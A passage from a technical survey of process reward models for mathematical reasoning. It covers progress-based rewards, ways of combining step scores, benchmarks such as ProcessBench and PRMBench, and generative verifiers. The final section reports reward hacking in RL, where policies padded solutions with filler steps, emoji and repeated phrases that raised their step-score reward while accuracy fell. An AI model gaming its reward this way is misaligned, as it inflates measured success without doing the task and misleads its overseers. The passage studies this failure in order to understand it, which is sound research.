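A toy experiment supports this. The policy had to write a ten-token sequence containing a hidden run of five tokens, and it got a reward only if the whole run appeared. With nearly exact advantages from a prover of moderate strength, the policy reached 100% accuracy in 350 training iterations and learned about ten times as efficiently as it did from the outcome reward alone. Provers that were too weak or too strong gave advantages close to zero and didn't help.

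Setlur and colleagues also present a theorem about which provers help. For a small learning rate $\eta$ and $\alpha = 1$, their proof leads to a lower bound on the policy's improvement of roughly

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big(A^{\mu}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big]\Big].$$

The first term is large if the prover distinguishes sharply between the steps the policy might take. The second is negative if the prover and the policy disagree about which steps are good.

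The first term can't be right in general. Consider a policy that fails whatever step it takes. A small update that only changes how often it takes each step can't make it succeed, yet the bound promises an improvement whenever the prover tells the steps apart. The proof appears to reverse a sign when it combines its inequalities. Expanding the same update directly gives

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[(A^{\pi})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}A^{\pi}\big]\Big],$$

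in which the prover contributes only through its agreement with the policy's own advantages. The practical advice largely survives, because a best-of-K prover ranks steps in the same order as the policy and often spreads them further apart. What doesn't survive is the suggestion that a prover's ability to tell steps apart is enough by itself. Over many updates, a prover might still lead a failing policy to prefixes from which it can succeed, but a bound on one update says nothing about that.

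### Results on Gemma 2

Setlur and colleagues tested the idea on three policies, Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which they had fine-tuned on MATH. They call their PRMs process advantage verifiers (PAVs). To build each one, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model with cross-entropy to predict the success rate of rollouts. The formula above converts its predictions into best-of-K values, and subtracting the value before a step from the value after it gives the advantage. The training loss is therefore the same kind as a step classifier's, but the target is different, and so is the way the predictions are used afterwards.

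Beam search with the combined reward was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. It was also 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient according to the paper's abstract, or 5 to 10 times according to its results section. This comparison changes both the search method and the scores, so it overstates what the scores contributed. Two other comparisons, both with the 9-billion-parameter policy, keep the search method fixed. Using the PAV only to choose among finished solutions gained about 4% over the ORM. Beam search with the combined reward was about eight times as efficient as beam search with Q-values alone, and this is the most direct evidence that advantages help.

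Provers of moderate strength also worked best here. For the smallest policy, a best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers. The largest policy did better when the 9-billion-parameter model was its prover than when it was its own prover.

Some of the gain in search may come from compensating for errors in the estimated Q-values rather than from better exploration. Setlur and colleagues found that the combined reward was better than the estimated Q-value at predicting whether an unfinished solution would succeed, especially in the early steps. An exact Q-value is the probability of success, and no other score computed from the same prefix could predict the outcome better, so the combined reward must have been compensating for errors in the estimates.

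In RL, the combined reward raised accuracy by 11% for the 2-billion-parameter policy and 15% for the 9-billion-parameter policy. Both ended more than 7% above policies trained with an ORM and were 5 to 6 times as sample-efficient. Earlier attempts to use automatically labelled PRMs in RL had gained only 1 or 2%. The smallest fine-tuned model was the best prover for both policies, even though they overtook it within a few updates. With beam search, the trained policy needed only 16 or 32 attempts to solve problems that the original policy had failed to solve in 256.

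These gains are large, but the main comparisons were with ORMs and Q-values. Setlur and colleagues did not compare a PAV with a classifier trained on human correctness labels, so the results are stronger evidence for preferring advantages to Q-values than for preferring advantages to correctness labels.

### Three costs of measuring progress

A step's advantage depends on the prover. If a prover always recalls the Sophie Germain identity, stating it earns a solution no credit, even though the solution needs that step or one like it. A fixed set of human labels therefore can't give the right score for every prover. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how to choose good provers automatically for a policy that keeps changing during training.

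*TrajEvolve* (2026) avoids the prover by testing whether a step was necessary. It takes a successful run in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks, deletes one action and replays the rest. The action gets credit only if the task now fails. In one run, the agent began by going to two irrelevant drawers and opening them. All four actions were valid but redundant. The method works only on successful runs and needs an environment that can replay actions. Deleting a line from a written proof is less informative, because the later lines still contain whatever the author derived from it.

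Advantages also take many rollouts to estimate. For each policy, Setlur and colleagues collected over 300,000 prefixes with about 20 rollouts each, or about six million completions. Each advantage is a difference between two noisy estimates. If a step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55, an estimate of that change from 20 rollouts before the step and 20 after has a standard deviation of about 0.16, three times the size of the change. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.025 would take about 780 rollouts before the step and 780 after. Training a model on many such estimates averages out much of the noise but adds the model's own prediction errors.

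The most serious objection is that a wrong step can make progress. In the flawed solution of $x=\sqrt{11-2x}+4$, step 5 gives the false equation $x^2-10x+5=0$. A solver who continues correctly from there gets $5\pm2\sqrt{5}$, which is wrong. Step 6 wrongly factorises the equation as $(x-5)(x-1)=0$, and anyone who then checks both roots in the original equation will get the correct answer, 5. Step 6 therefore probably has a large advantage.

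An advantage also does not reliably penalise a mistake. Xie and colleagues found that rollouts can give a wrong step a high reward, and subtracting the previous value removes that reward. But if the prover nearly always corrects the mistake, the penalty is almost zero. Setlur and colleagues accept this because their goal is right answers. Accepting it gives up the safety argument that Lightman and colleagues made for process feedback, which was that it rewards reasoning humans endorse.

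### When the policy never succeeds

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) tests progress rewards where a dense reward ought to be most useful. The policy receives a list of links in a graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, leading out from a centre, and has to write the path from the centre to a given end point. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, never found a correct path during training, so outcome rewards taught it nothing.

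The policy learned nothing from progress rewards either when the prover was a best-of-4 version of the starting policy. No rollout succeeded from any prefix, so every advantage was zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then built provers from two better models, which solved about 65% and 85% of these graphs. With these provers, 50 to 60% of the advantages were non-zero, but the policy still solved no graphs, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words.

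They suspect that the provers were poorly aligned with the policy, and the corrected formula supports this. If a policy fails after every step, its advantages are all zero, so a prover's advantages can't align with them. The provers may also have been too strong. They too were best-of-4 versions, and four attempts by a model with 65% accuracy succeed 98.5% of the time if the graphs are about equally hard and the attempts are independent. Setlur and colleagues' advice would have counted against using such a prover.

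Progress rewards worked on a much easier graph, which the policy could solve about 20% of the time at the start, but so did every other method in the comparison, including plain outcome rewards. The policy finally solved the hard graph when moderately easier graphs were added to the training data and only the final answer was rewarded. The experiment covers one artificial task and one small model, and Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own version of the method, using fresh rollouts in place of a trained PAV. It still shows that a non-zero reward at every step is not necessarily useful.

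A correctness score has an advantage here because it can still separate sound steps from unsound ones when every rollout fails. *VeriGate* (2026) uses this by training on final answers where they provide a signal and falling back on a PRM's step scores when every sampled solution to a problem is wrong.

### Checking only the pivotal steps

If only a few steps matter, measuring every step wastes most of the rollouts. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) present ProVer in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. ProVer first looks for the pivotal decision, then measures only that. They apply it to agents, which are language models that act in an environment over many turns. The method builds on GRPO, the common form of RL that compares each attempt with others at the same task.

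ProVer samples eight attempts and continues if between one and three succeed. A language model judge compares a successful attempt with the failures and picks out a segment of up to four turns that may explain the different outcomes. The policy then makes eight new attempts from the state just before the segment and eight from the state just after it. If the success rate is higher from the later state, the increase becomes a bonus for the segment's tokens.

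Jung and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters on household tasks, online shopping and question answering with a search tool. ProVer raised the average score from GRPO's 54.1 to 59.4 for the smaller model and from 60.1 to 64.4 for the larger one, relative gains of 9.91% and 7.12%. Giving GRPO the same number of extra attempts did not help. Using a judge's scores directly as credit did worse than ProVer on average, at 54.3 and 62.3. For the larger model, ProVer generated only 2 to 17% more tokens than GRPO.

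Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing the right segment. On the question-answering task, between 58.5% and 72.4% of the segments that judges chose had a positive measured effect, depending on the judge, compared with 19.5% of random segments. The larger model averaged 59.7 when the team trained it with random segments but kept the rollouts and the bonus, which was no better than plain GRPO.

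ProVer measures advantage under the policy in training, which according to Setlur and colleagues should add nothing to outcome rewards. Their argument concerns the expected gradient, but real training estimates the gradient from a handful of attempts, and more precise credit for one segment can reduce the noise in that estimate. ProVer also departs from the argument's assumptions by keeping positive advantage estimates and discarding negative ones. As Jung and colleagues point out, this gives even a segment with no effect a positive bonus on average. If the policy succeeds 25% of the time both before and after a segment, eight attempts on each side give a positive difference about 39% of the time, and the judges' segments gave one clearly more often.

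The reported scores are averages of three evaluation runs, so their error margins don't show how much the results would vary if the team repeated the training. ProVer also needs at least one success among its eight attempts, which rules out tasks like the hard graph.

Its judge addresses the problem of wrong steps that help. The prompt forbids choosing a malformed or error-producing action just because a later recovery led to success, but allows choosing the correction. An action therefore earns the bonus only if it looks sound to the judge and raises the measured chance of success.

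## From step scores to a solution's score, and what the tests show

Best-of-N selection needs one number for each solution, but a PRM produces one for each step. Developers usually multiply the step scores $p_1,\dots,p_H$, take the lowest, or use only the last:

$$S_{\text{product}}=\prod_{i=1}^{H}p_i,\qquad S_{\text{min}}=\min_i\, p_i,\qquad S_{\text{last}}=p_H$$

The choice of how to combine step scores can reverse the ranking of two solutions. Suppose a classifier gives 0.98 to every step of a fifty-step solution, while in a ten-step solution to the same problem it gives 0.98 to nine steps and 0.5 to one in the middle.

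| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty steps at 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Nine steps at 0.98, one at 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The product favours the solution with the coin-flip step, the minimum strongly favours the other one, and the last score can't separate them.

The product assumes that each score is the probability that a step is correct if all the earlier ones are. If that assumption holds, its ranking is right, because fifty separate 2% risks add up to more than a single 50% risk. But a score of 0.98 may not mean a 2% risk. If each of the fifty steps were 99.9% likely to be correct, the whole solution would be free of errors 95% of the time, and a product of 0.36 would badly underrate it. If sound steps score 0.98, a solution made up entirely of them ranks below the ten-step one once it has 44 steps. Lightman and colleagues note that the product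 creates a slight bias of this kind against longer solutions.

The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. A solution can't be more likely to be fully correct than its weakest step is, so the minimum is an upper limit on the probability that every step is correct, which the product is meant to estimate. The minimum equals that probability only if the weakest step is wrong whenever any step is. That is plausible when several steps depend on one questionable claim, but not when a solution contains several unrelated calculations. The minimum also ignores the number of doubtful steps, so five steps at 0.5 lower the score no more than one does.

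Taking the $H$-th root of the product would remove the penalty for length, but a single bad step would then lower the score less in a longer solution. One step at 0.5 and nine at 0.98 give a score of 0.92, while one at 0.5 and forty-nine at 0.98 give 0.97.

Lightman and colleagues found that the product of the step scores and their minimum gave accuracies within a percentage point of each other, however neutral steps were counted.

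### The last score and rollout labels

The last step's score is a sensible choice if it summarises the whole solution, as it should for a PRM trained on rollout labels. The completer has nothing left to write after the final step, so that step's label depends only on whether the answer is right and is the same label an ORM trains on.

Zhang and colleagues argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the other two rules, the product and the minimum, misuse scores that estimate the chance of eventual success. The product of such scores has no useful meaning, and the minimum is little better. A good solution to a hard problem may start at 0.05, because most attempts fail, and finish at 1. Its lowest score then reflects the difficulty of the problem rather than a flaw in the solution.

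They report that using the last step's score worked significantly better for PRMs trained on rollouts, and worse for those trained on human or judge labels. Their detailed results fit this pattern less neatly. The table gives the average accuracy over seven test collections when each PRM chose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A majority vote got 66.2%.

| PRM | Source of labels | Product | Minimum | Last |
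|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Rollouts | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |
| The team's classifier on Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| The team's classifier on PRM800K | Human annotators | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts filtered by a judge | 67.6 | 67.1 | 66.1 |

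Using the last step's score as the solution's score worked best for only one of the four PRMs trained on plain rollout labels, and for none of them when a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions.

Much of the shortfall comes from MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. On the larger policy's solutions to these, RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B chose correctly 84.6% of the time using the product of the step scores and 71.7% using the last score. Without MMLU STEM, the last score is best for three of the four PRMs on the smaller policy's solutions, though for one of them by less than a tenth of a point. These PRMs were trained on mathematics problems, and their training data may have included few solutions whose final step just names an option. The last score therefore works fairly well on problems like those in the training data, but it isn't a safe general rule.

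Zhang and colleagues concede that judging a solution only by its last step's score departs from the original purpose of a PRM. An ORM can do the same job with much cheaper labels.

A poorly matched rule can also make a classifier look worse than it is. Gan and colleagues rank solutions by the last score for every PRM they compare, including a step classifier trained on PRM800K, whose labels stop at the first error. Ideally, that classifier's last score is the probability that the final step is correct given that all earlier steps are correct, so it doesn't account for the chance of an earlier error. The classifier averaged 69.1% across six policies, compared with 73.9% for a model trained only on outcomes. On solutions by one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, it got 46.0%, below the 51.6% the policy gets with a single attempt.

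The rule probably explains some of that gap, although the mismatch doesn't always hurt performance. Gadetsky and colleagues trained their unsupervised PRM to predict the first error and found that using the last step's score worked slightly better than using the product of all the step scores.

### What best-of-N misses

Best-of-N tests check only the final answer. A PRM can therefore lose accuracy by correctly giving a low score to a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, while a PRM that fails to detect the fault isn't penalized.

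Zhang and colleagues tested how often PRMs overlook such faults. They used the 521 solutions in ProcessBench, the benchmark for locating the first error, that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. Half of these solutions come from Omni-MATH. The first column of figures combines the results for all 521.

| Model | Error located despite a right answer | Best of 8, by product | ProcessBench F1 |
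|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14% | 64.2 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 17% | 64.8 | 42.1 |
| The team's classifier on PRM800K | 33% | 64.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 56% | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 66% | 69.3 | 78.3 |

Every PRM the team tested, except the two it released, found fewer than half of these errors on average. The classifier the team trained on Math-Shepherd data found only 4%.

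Zhang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of test can rank PRMs in opposite orders. They compared classifiers trained on their own rollout labels, judge labels or human labels, and the ranking in best-of-8 was the reverse of the ranking on ProcessBench. The classifier trained on rollout labels was the best at choosing answers and the worst at finding errors.

This reversal is real but limited. The classifier trained on Math-Shepherd data did worst on both tests, and the five PRMs in the table rank in the same order on both. The best-of-8 differences are also about as large as the effect of changing how step scores are combined. Switching the human-labelled classifier from the product of its step scores to the minimum raises its result from 64.9 to 65.6, almost level with the leader's 65.9.

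Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBENCH*, compared best-of-8 with their own test of error detection. For seven PRMs and two test collections, they found almost no relation, with a rank correlation of −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. With thirteen PRMs and four collections, the correlation was 0.28. These results suggest that best-of-N accuracy is a poor guide to how well a PRM finds errors, but not that the two skills conflict.

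### Drift from process to outcome

When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score has the most influence on the solution's rank. Zhang and colleagues found that the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and two versions of EurusPRM. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs were largely ranking solutions by their answers, as an ORM does. The proportion was much lower for the two released Qwen PRMs.

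Zhang and colleagues attribute PRMs' focus on the final answer to their being developed for best-of-N, but the labels may be enough to explain it. When a solution's answer is wrong, its final step always gets a rollout label of 0, but the completer may still have reached the right answer from every earlier step. A PRM that learned those labels well would often give its lowest score to the final step of a wrong solution. The EurusPRMs get their step scores from an ORM trained on whole-solution labels, so it is also unsurprising that their scores depend on the answer.

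Gan and colleagues ran a cleaner test of how much best-of-N depends on step labels. Their model, which links each step's state to the next, normally trains on both step and outcome labels, so they retrained it on each kind alone.

| Training labels | Best-of-N | Beam search | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps and outcomes | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 |
| Outcomes only | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 |
| Steps only | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 |

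Removing every step label lowered the best-of-N score by 0.2 points and the ProcessBench score by 9.6 points. A developer who looked only at best-of-N would conclude that step labels were nearly worthless. The benefit of step labels looks smaller in the last row, where the model trained only on them was just 2.1 points better at locating errors than the model trained without them. But step labels were much scarcer, with one step-labelled solution for every three outcome-labelled ones.

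Outcome-trained models can evidently learn something about steps. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, on ProcessBench by giving it each prefix as a separate input. It scored an F1 of 38.9, higher than several PRMs, including Math-Shepherd's. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also tests outcome-trained models on ProcessBench, and one of its methods classifies a step by how much the score changes from the end of the previous step. This suits a score that predicts success, because a mistake should lower the score even if it stays above a fixed cut-off.

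### Which test should count

Gadetsky and colleagues find the same kind of mismatch but draw the opposite conclusion, that a reward model's accuracy is an incomplete proxy for its usefulness and that a PRM can be useful without locating errors perfectly. They had ten PRMs choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and their average scores all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%. Their own PRM, trained without correctness labels, got 60.1%, although its F1 on ProcessBench averages only about 48.

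The tie is limited evidence, because results for a single PRM varied by as much as two points between random seeds on some collections. The rule for combining scores matters here too. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B score 60.4% and 60.6% in this comparison. In Zhang and colleagues' results for the same policy and three nearly identical collections, the Qwen PRM leads by 4.8 points when the step scores are multiplied, but by only 1.6 when just the last score is used, as Gadetsky and colleagues do. Using just the last score ignores the scores for earlier steps, so a PRM's judgement of those steps can't help the ranking much.

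Still, Gadetsky and colleagues have a point about what developers want from a PRM. If the only aim is to pick a right answer from eight attempts, ProcessBench measures a skill that seems to add little. But the faults that best-of-N doesn't measure matter a great deal when someone will read the reasoning or the problem has no answer key.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs in step-by-step search, where good step judgement should help more directly. They had a policy propose eight candidates for each step and kept the one the PRM scored highest. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM this reached 66.6%, against 66.5% for an ORM of the same size that chose among eight finished solutions. With the 7-billion-parameter PRM it reached 63.5%, one point above a majority vote. They suggest that the step most likely to be correct isn't always the one that leads to the answer, and that a model that predicts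 success may be better suited to search. This is close to Setlur and colleagues' case for progress rewards, although Zhang and colleagues want PRMs to judge correctness.

### The same classifier with better labels

The two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues released, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, are plain step classifiers trained with cross-entropy. The loss has no term for progress and none that ties one step's score to another's. The team changed the data instead, keeping only solutions on which rollouts and a model judge agreed.

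Here is how the 7-billion-parameter version compares with classifiers that the team trained from the same starting model.

| Training data | Flawed Omni-MATH solutions: error located | Flawless Omni-MATH solutions: passed | Average F1, all collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd rollouts | 4.0% | 95.0% | 28.9 |
| The team's unfiltered rollouts | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.1% | 56.5 |
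| Filtered labels | 55.2% | 83.0% | 73.5 |

This is the strongest evidence that much of the step classifier's weakness comes from its labels. An objection to cross-entropy applies equally to all four rows, so it can't explain the 45-point difference between the first and the last. The 72-billion-parameter version reached 78.3.

The filtered classifier also did better than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the judge that helped label its training data. The judge's own F1 on ProcessBench is 61.2, about 12 points below that of the much smaller classifier. Rollouts and judges make different kinds of mistakes, so requiring them to agree probably removed many labeling errors that either would have made alone.

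The experiment does not isolate the effect of label quality, however. Filtering the team's smaller dataset only roughly matched the 46.5 from the judge's labels, so much of the gain from there to 73.5 presumably came from having more data. On filtered data, Zhang and colleagues found that cross-entropy on hard labels did better than squared error on soft labels, but both losses treat each step separately. They did not test a loss that ties the steps together, so the results show that better data can greatly improve the plain classifier, but not whether such a loss would improve it further.

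The PRMs improved more at detecting errors than at choosing answers. In best-of-8, the 7-billion-parameter PRM beat a majority vote on all seven collections, by 1.4 points on average. The 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 69.3%, just above the ORM's 68.9%. The smaller PRM lost its advantage when a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions, scoring 69.9% against 70.2% for a majority vote.

With 64 solutions per problem from the smaller policy, the ORM scored 60.5% and the larger PRM scored 59.2%. The ORM's lead comes entirely from AIME 2024, where it solved four more of the 30 problems. On MATH-500, the PRM scored 87.8% and the ORM 82.0%.

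### Planted errors in PRMBench

ProcessBench measures whether a PRM finds an error but not which kinds of error it misses. PRMBench, by Song and colleagues, sorts errors into types. It has 6,216 samples with 83,456 step labels, and its solutions average 13.4 steps.

To build it, Song and colleagues took completely correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o introduce a particular kind of fault into each one. They discarded outputs with the wrong structure. Volunteers checked a tenth of the samples and found the modification reasonable in over 92% of them. One category instead contains several correct solutions to the same problem, to test whether a PRM marks correct steps as wrong.

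The main measure, PRMScore, is an average of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising faulty ones. Random guessing scores about 50. The table compares the best classifier, the joint-best prompted model and human volunteers.

| Category | What is wrong with the solution | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Unnecessary steps | 50.4 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
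| Circular logic | The argument returns to an earlier step | 58.8 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
| Counterfactual | A claim contradicts established facts | 73.7 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Step contradiction | Two steps conflict | 71.1 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| Domain inconsistency | A rule from another setting does not apply here | 72.2 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
| Overconfidence | A false claim in a very confident tone | 78.6 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
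| Missing prerequisite | A necessary condition is absent | 60.3 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
| Deception | A subtly altered statement that looks correct | 71.2 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| Multiple solutions | Nothing | 99.4 | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| Overall | | 68.2 | 68.8 | 83.8 |

The classifier matches or beats the prompted model at detecting false or contradictory statements. It does poorly on other faults, such as a missing condition, where there is no false statement to mark. The prompted model does no better on missing conditions.

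The classifiers miss nearly all redundant steps. The larger Qwen PRM flags 5.4% of them and the smaller one 3.5%, whereas Gemini 2.0 Thinking flags 47.1%. GPT-4o flags 70.4%, but it also rejects a third of the good steps in those solutions. A PRM can get a PRMScore of 50.4 while detecting almost no redundancy, because its F1 for correct steps stays above 90 when it accepts nearly every step.

The low score on redundancy is a failure only by PRMBench's criteria. A redundant step is correct, so a classifier trained on correct/incorrect labels should give it a high score. Song and colleagues ask each model to rate redundancy as well as validity, which a general model can do but a classifier with a single output can't. The low score is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier learned its task. It confirms that the task leaves out whether a step contributes anything, which better labels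 of the same kind wouldn't change. Song and colleagues note that redundant steps are often labelled neutral in PRM800K, and they suggest training on fewer neutral examples. Keeping those examples and labelling them separately would preserve more information.

Some of the benchmark's labels for outright errors are also debatable. One of its examples asks for the value of

$$\left(1+\cos\tfrac{\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{3\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{5\pi}{8}\right)\left(1+\cos\tfrac{7\pi}{8}\right),$$

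which is 1/8. The solution correctly reduces this to $\sin^2\frac{\pi}{8}\,\sin^2\frac{3\pi}{8}$, then makes a detour through the formula for a sum of sines. PRMBench marks steps 8 to 15 wrong. But step 9 states a true identity, steps 10 and 11 apply it correctly, and step 15 gives the right answer. The first false value appears in step 12, which evaluates the sine of 45° as 1.

Step 12 is false, but Math-Shepherd's PRM scored it 73.8 out of 100 and Gemini 2.0 Thinking gave it full marks. The PRM also gave steps 9 and 10 about 78, which is hard to fault if the question is whether they are true. This example is in the benchmark's category for claims that contradict established facts, so even that category partly tests whether a step is useful.

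Many open PRMs also accept too many faulty steps. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepted 95.0% of the correct steps and caught 13.0% of the faulty ones. The larger Qwen PRM accepted 93.8% and caught 38.7%, while GPT-4o accepted 82.9% and caught 58.2%. A stricter cut-off would catch more faults but also reject more correct steps, so some of the difference between classifiers and prompted models may come from different cut-offs.

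All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. Frontier models have improved a great deal since, so the 15-point gap between the best model tested and the volunteers is a poor guide to what a current model could do. The result on redundancy is more likely to hold for newer models, because it follows from what the labels mean.

### Writing out a check before the verdict

A step classifier gives its verdict in a single pass, so it has no room to redo a calculation. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out a check of the solution before giving its verdict. It can recompute a sum, substitute a root back into an equation, or try a different method. If it reads the whole solution first, it can also use a later contradiction as evidence about an earlier step.

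The simplest generative verifier is a general model with a suitable prompt. The one Zhang and colleagues wrote asks the model to analyse each paragraph in turn, recalculating where necessary, and to stop at the first error. On ProcessBench, prompted models had a very wide range of scores:

| Verifier | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted reasoning model | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Step classifier | 78.3 |
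| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Step classifier | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted reasoning model | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted general model | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted general model | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | Prompted mathematics model | 45.5 |

Writing out a check isn't enough by itself, since the last three models could do that and still scored lower than a classifier a tenth the size of two of them. The top score overall and the top score among open prompted models both came from models trained to reason at length. When given room to look for problems, QwQ-32B-Preview seems to find some that aren't there, a weakness that o1-mini mostly avoids. On Omni-MATH, QwQ-32B-Preview located 55.7% of the errors, about as many as the 7-billion-parameter classifier, but it passed only 68.0% of the flawless solutions, compared with the classifier's 83.0%.

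The advantage nearly disappears on PRMBench, where o1-mini scored 68.8 on a subset of 394 samples and the larger Qwen classifier scored 68.2 on the full set. QwQ-32B-Preview scored 63.6, below both Qwen classifiers. The errors GPT-4o inserted may differ from those policies make naturally, and the debatable labels would penalise a verifier that carefully checks whether each line is true.

Generative verifiers have the same problem as classifiers when choosing among solutions. Zhang and colleagues first had each prompted model mark steps as correct or incorrect, then picked the solution with the highest proportion of steps marked correct. With QwQ-32B-Preview as the verifier, this scored 65.3%, lower than a majority vote. Many solutions probably tied at 100%. An error also lowers the proportion less in a longer solution, as happens with the $H$-th root.

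They then ran a knockout tournament in which the model compared two solutions at a time, which takes seven comparisons for eight solutions. This raised QwQ-32B-Preview's score to 67.6%, the same as the 7-billion-parameter classifier's, but it required generating much more text. The larger classifier scored 69.3%. So the earlier method of turning step verdicts into a choice had lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's score by more than two points.

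More recent work trains generative verifiers specifically for this task. In the November 2026 comparison in *GPRM*, the best of them score 74 to 76 on ProcessBench, about the same as Duan and colleagues' plain 7-billion-parameter classifier from 2025 and below the larger Qwen classifier. Gan and colleagues' model scored 65.8 in September 2026, but it has only 4 billion parameters and used a fifth of PRM800K for its step labels. The models differ in size and training data, but these comparisons give no sign that specialised PRMs score much higher than the well-labelled classifiers of early 2025, or that any has reached the 87.9 of a general reasoning model from 2024.

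## Step scores as a reward in reinforcement learning

When a PRM is used only to choose among finished solutions, its scoring errors can at worst lead to a bad choice. In RL, the scores also change the policy, which moves over hundreds of updates towards whatever scores highly. If solutions can score higher without being better, the policy learns to raise its reward without improving at the task, which is called reward hacking.

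The standard approach treats each step's score as a reward that the policy collects when it writes the step. RL then judges a step by its return, the total reward from that step to the end of the solution:

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{H} r_i$$

Training makes a step more likely if its return is above a baseline, roughly the average return. Suppose one solution has five good steps that each score 0.95 and another has twenty filler steps that each score 0.9. Adding the scores gives a return of 4.75 for the good solution and 18 for the filler. Multiplying them, as Lightman and colleagues did to rank solutions, gives 0.77 for the good solution and 0.12 for the filler.

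Adding the step scores rewards the policy for length, even if the classifier scores every step correctly, because filler can be free of errors. Probabilities are also never negative, so even a step with a very low probability of being correct adds a little to the total.

### Training runs where reward rose and accuracy fell

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained the small model Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The model's reward was the sum of its step scores, plus 5 points for a right answer. The step scores came from a classifier trained on hard rollout labels, as in Math-Shepherd.

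The policy learned to write many short steps. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern" (scored 0.98), "Find known numbers" (0.97) and "Establish formula" (0.96), and eventually wrote steps of a single word or emoji. The classifier gave those only 0.12 to 0.20, but each one added to the total. The solution's return was 146.42, so the 5 points for a right answer made little difference.

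Before training, the policy solved 24.9% of MATH problems. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 30.6%. With step scores added, accuracy was 11.2% after the first pass through the data and fell further in later passes. Normalising the step scores only delayed the decline. Accuracy was 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five. Adding an ORM's score instead made no difference, probably because the policy already got exact feedback on its answers.

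Gao and colleagues also padded a correct solution by hand. Adding nonsense steps such as "Step done", or repeating a step from the middle, gave it a higher return than the original. Two common remedies, dividing the reward by the number of steps and subtracting a penalty for each step, still favoured some kinds of padding.

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang and colleagues removed the answer check and used step scores as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 57,000 problems, scoring its steps with a classifier trained on Math-Shepherd data. The reward rose quickly, but the policy's output became long and repetitive and its accuracy fell. They measured repetition as the share of two- or three-word sequences that duplicated an earlier one, and this share came close to its maximum.

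In one example of reward hacking, a model has to find the sum of the first nine terms of an arithmetic sequence whose fourth and sixth terms add up to 18. It correctly finds that the fifth term is 9, but then writes 9 · 99 instead of 9 · 9. It starts again, writes "Let's solve the first 9 terms" over and over, and finally writes only "Let9".

The table compares the resulting policy with one trained only on whether its answers were right.

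| Test | Step classifier only | Answer checking only |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 76.2% |
| Minerva Math | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.5% | 38.0% |
| AMC 2023 | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 16.6% |

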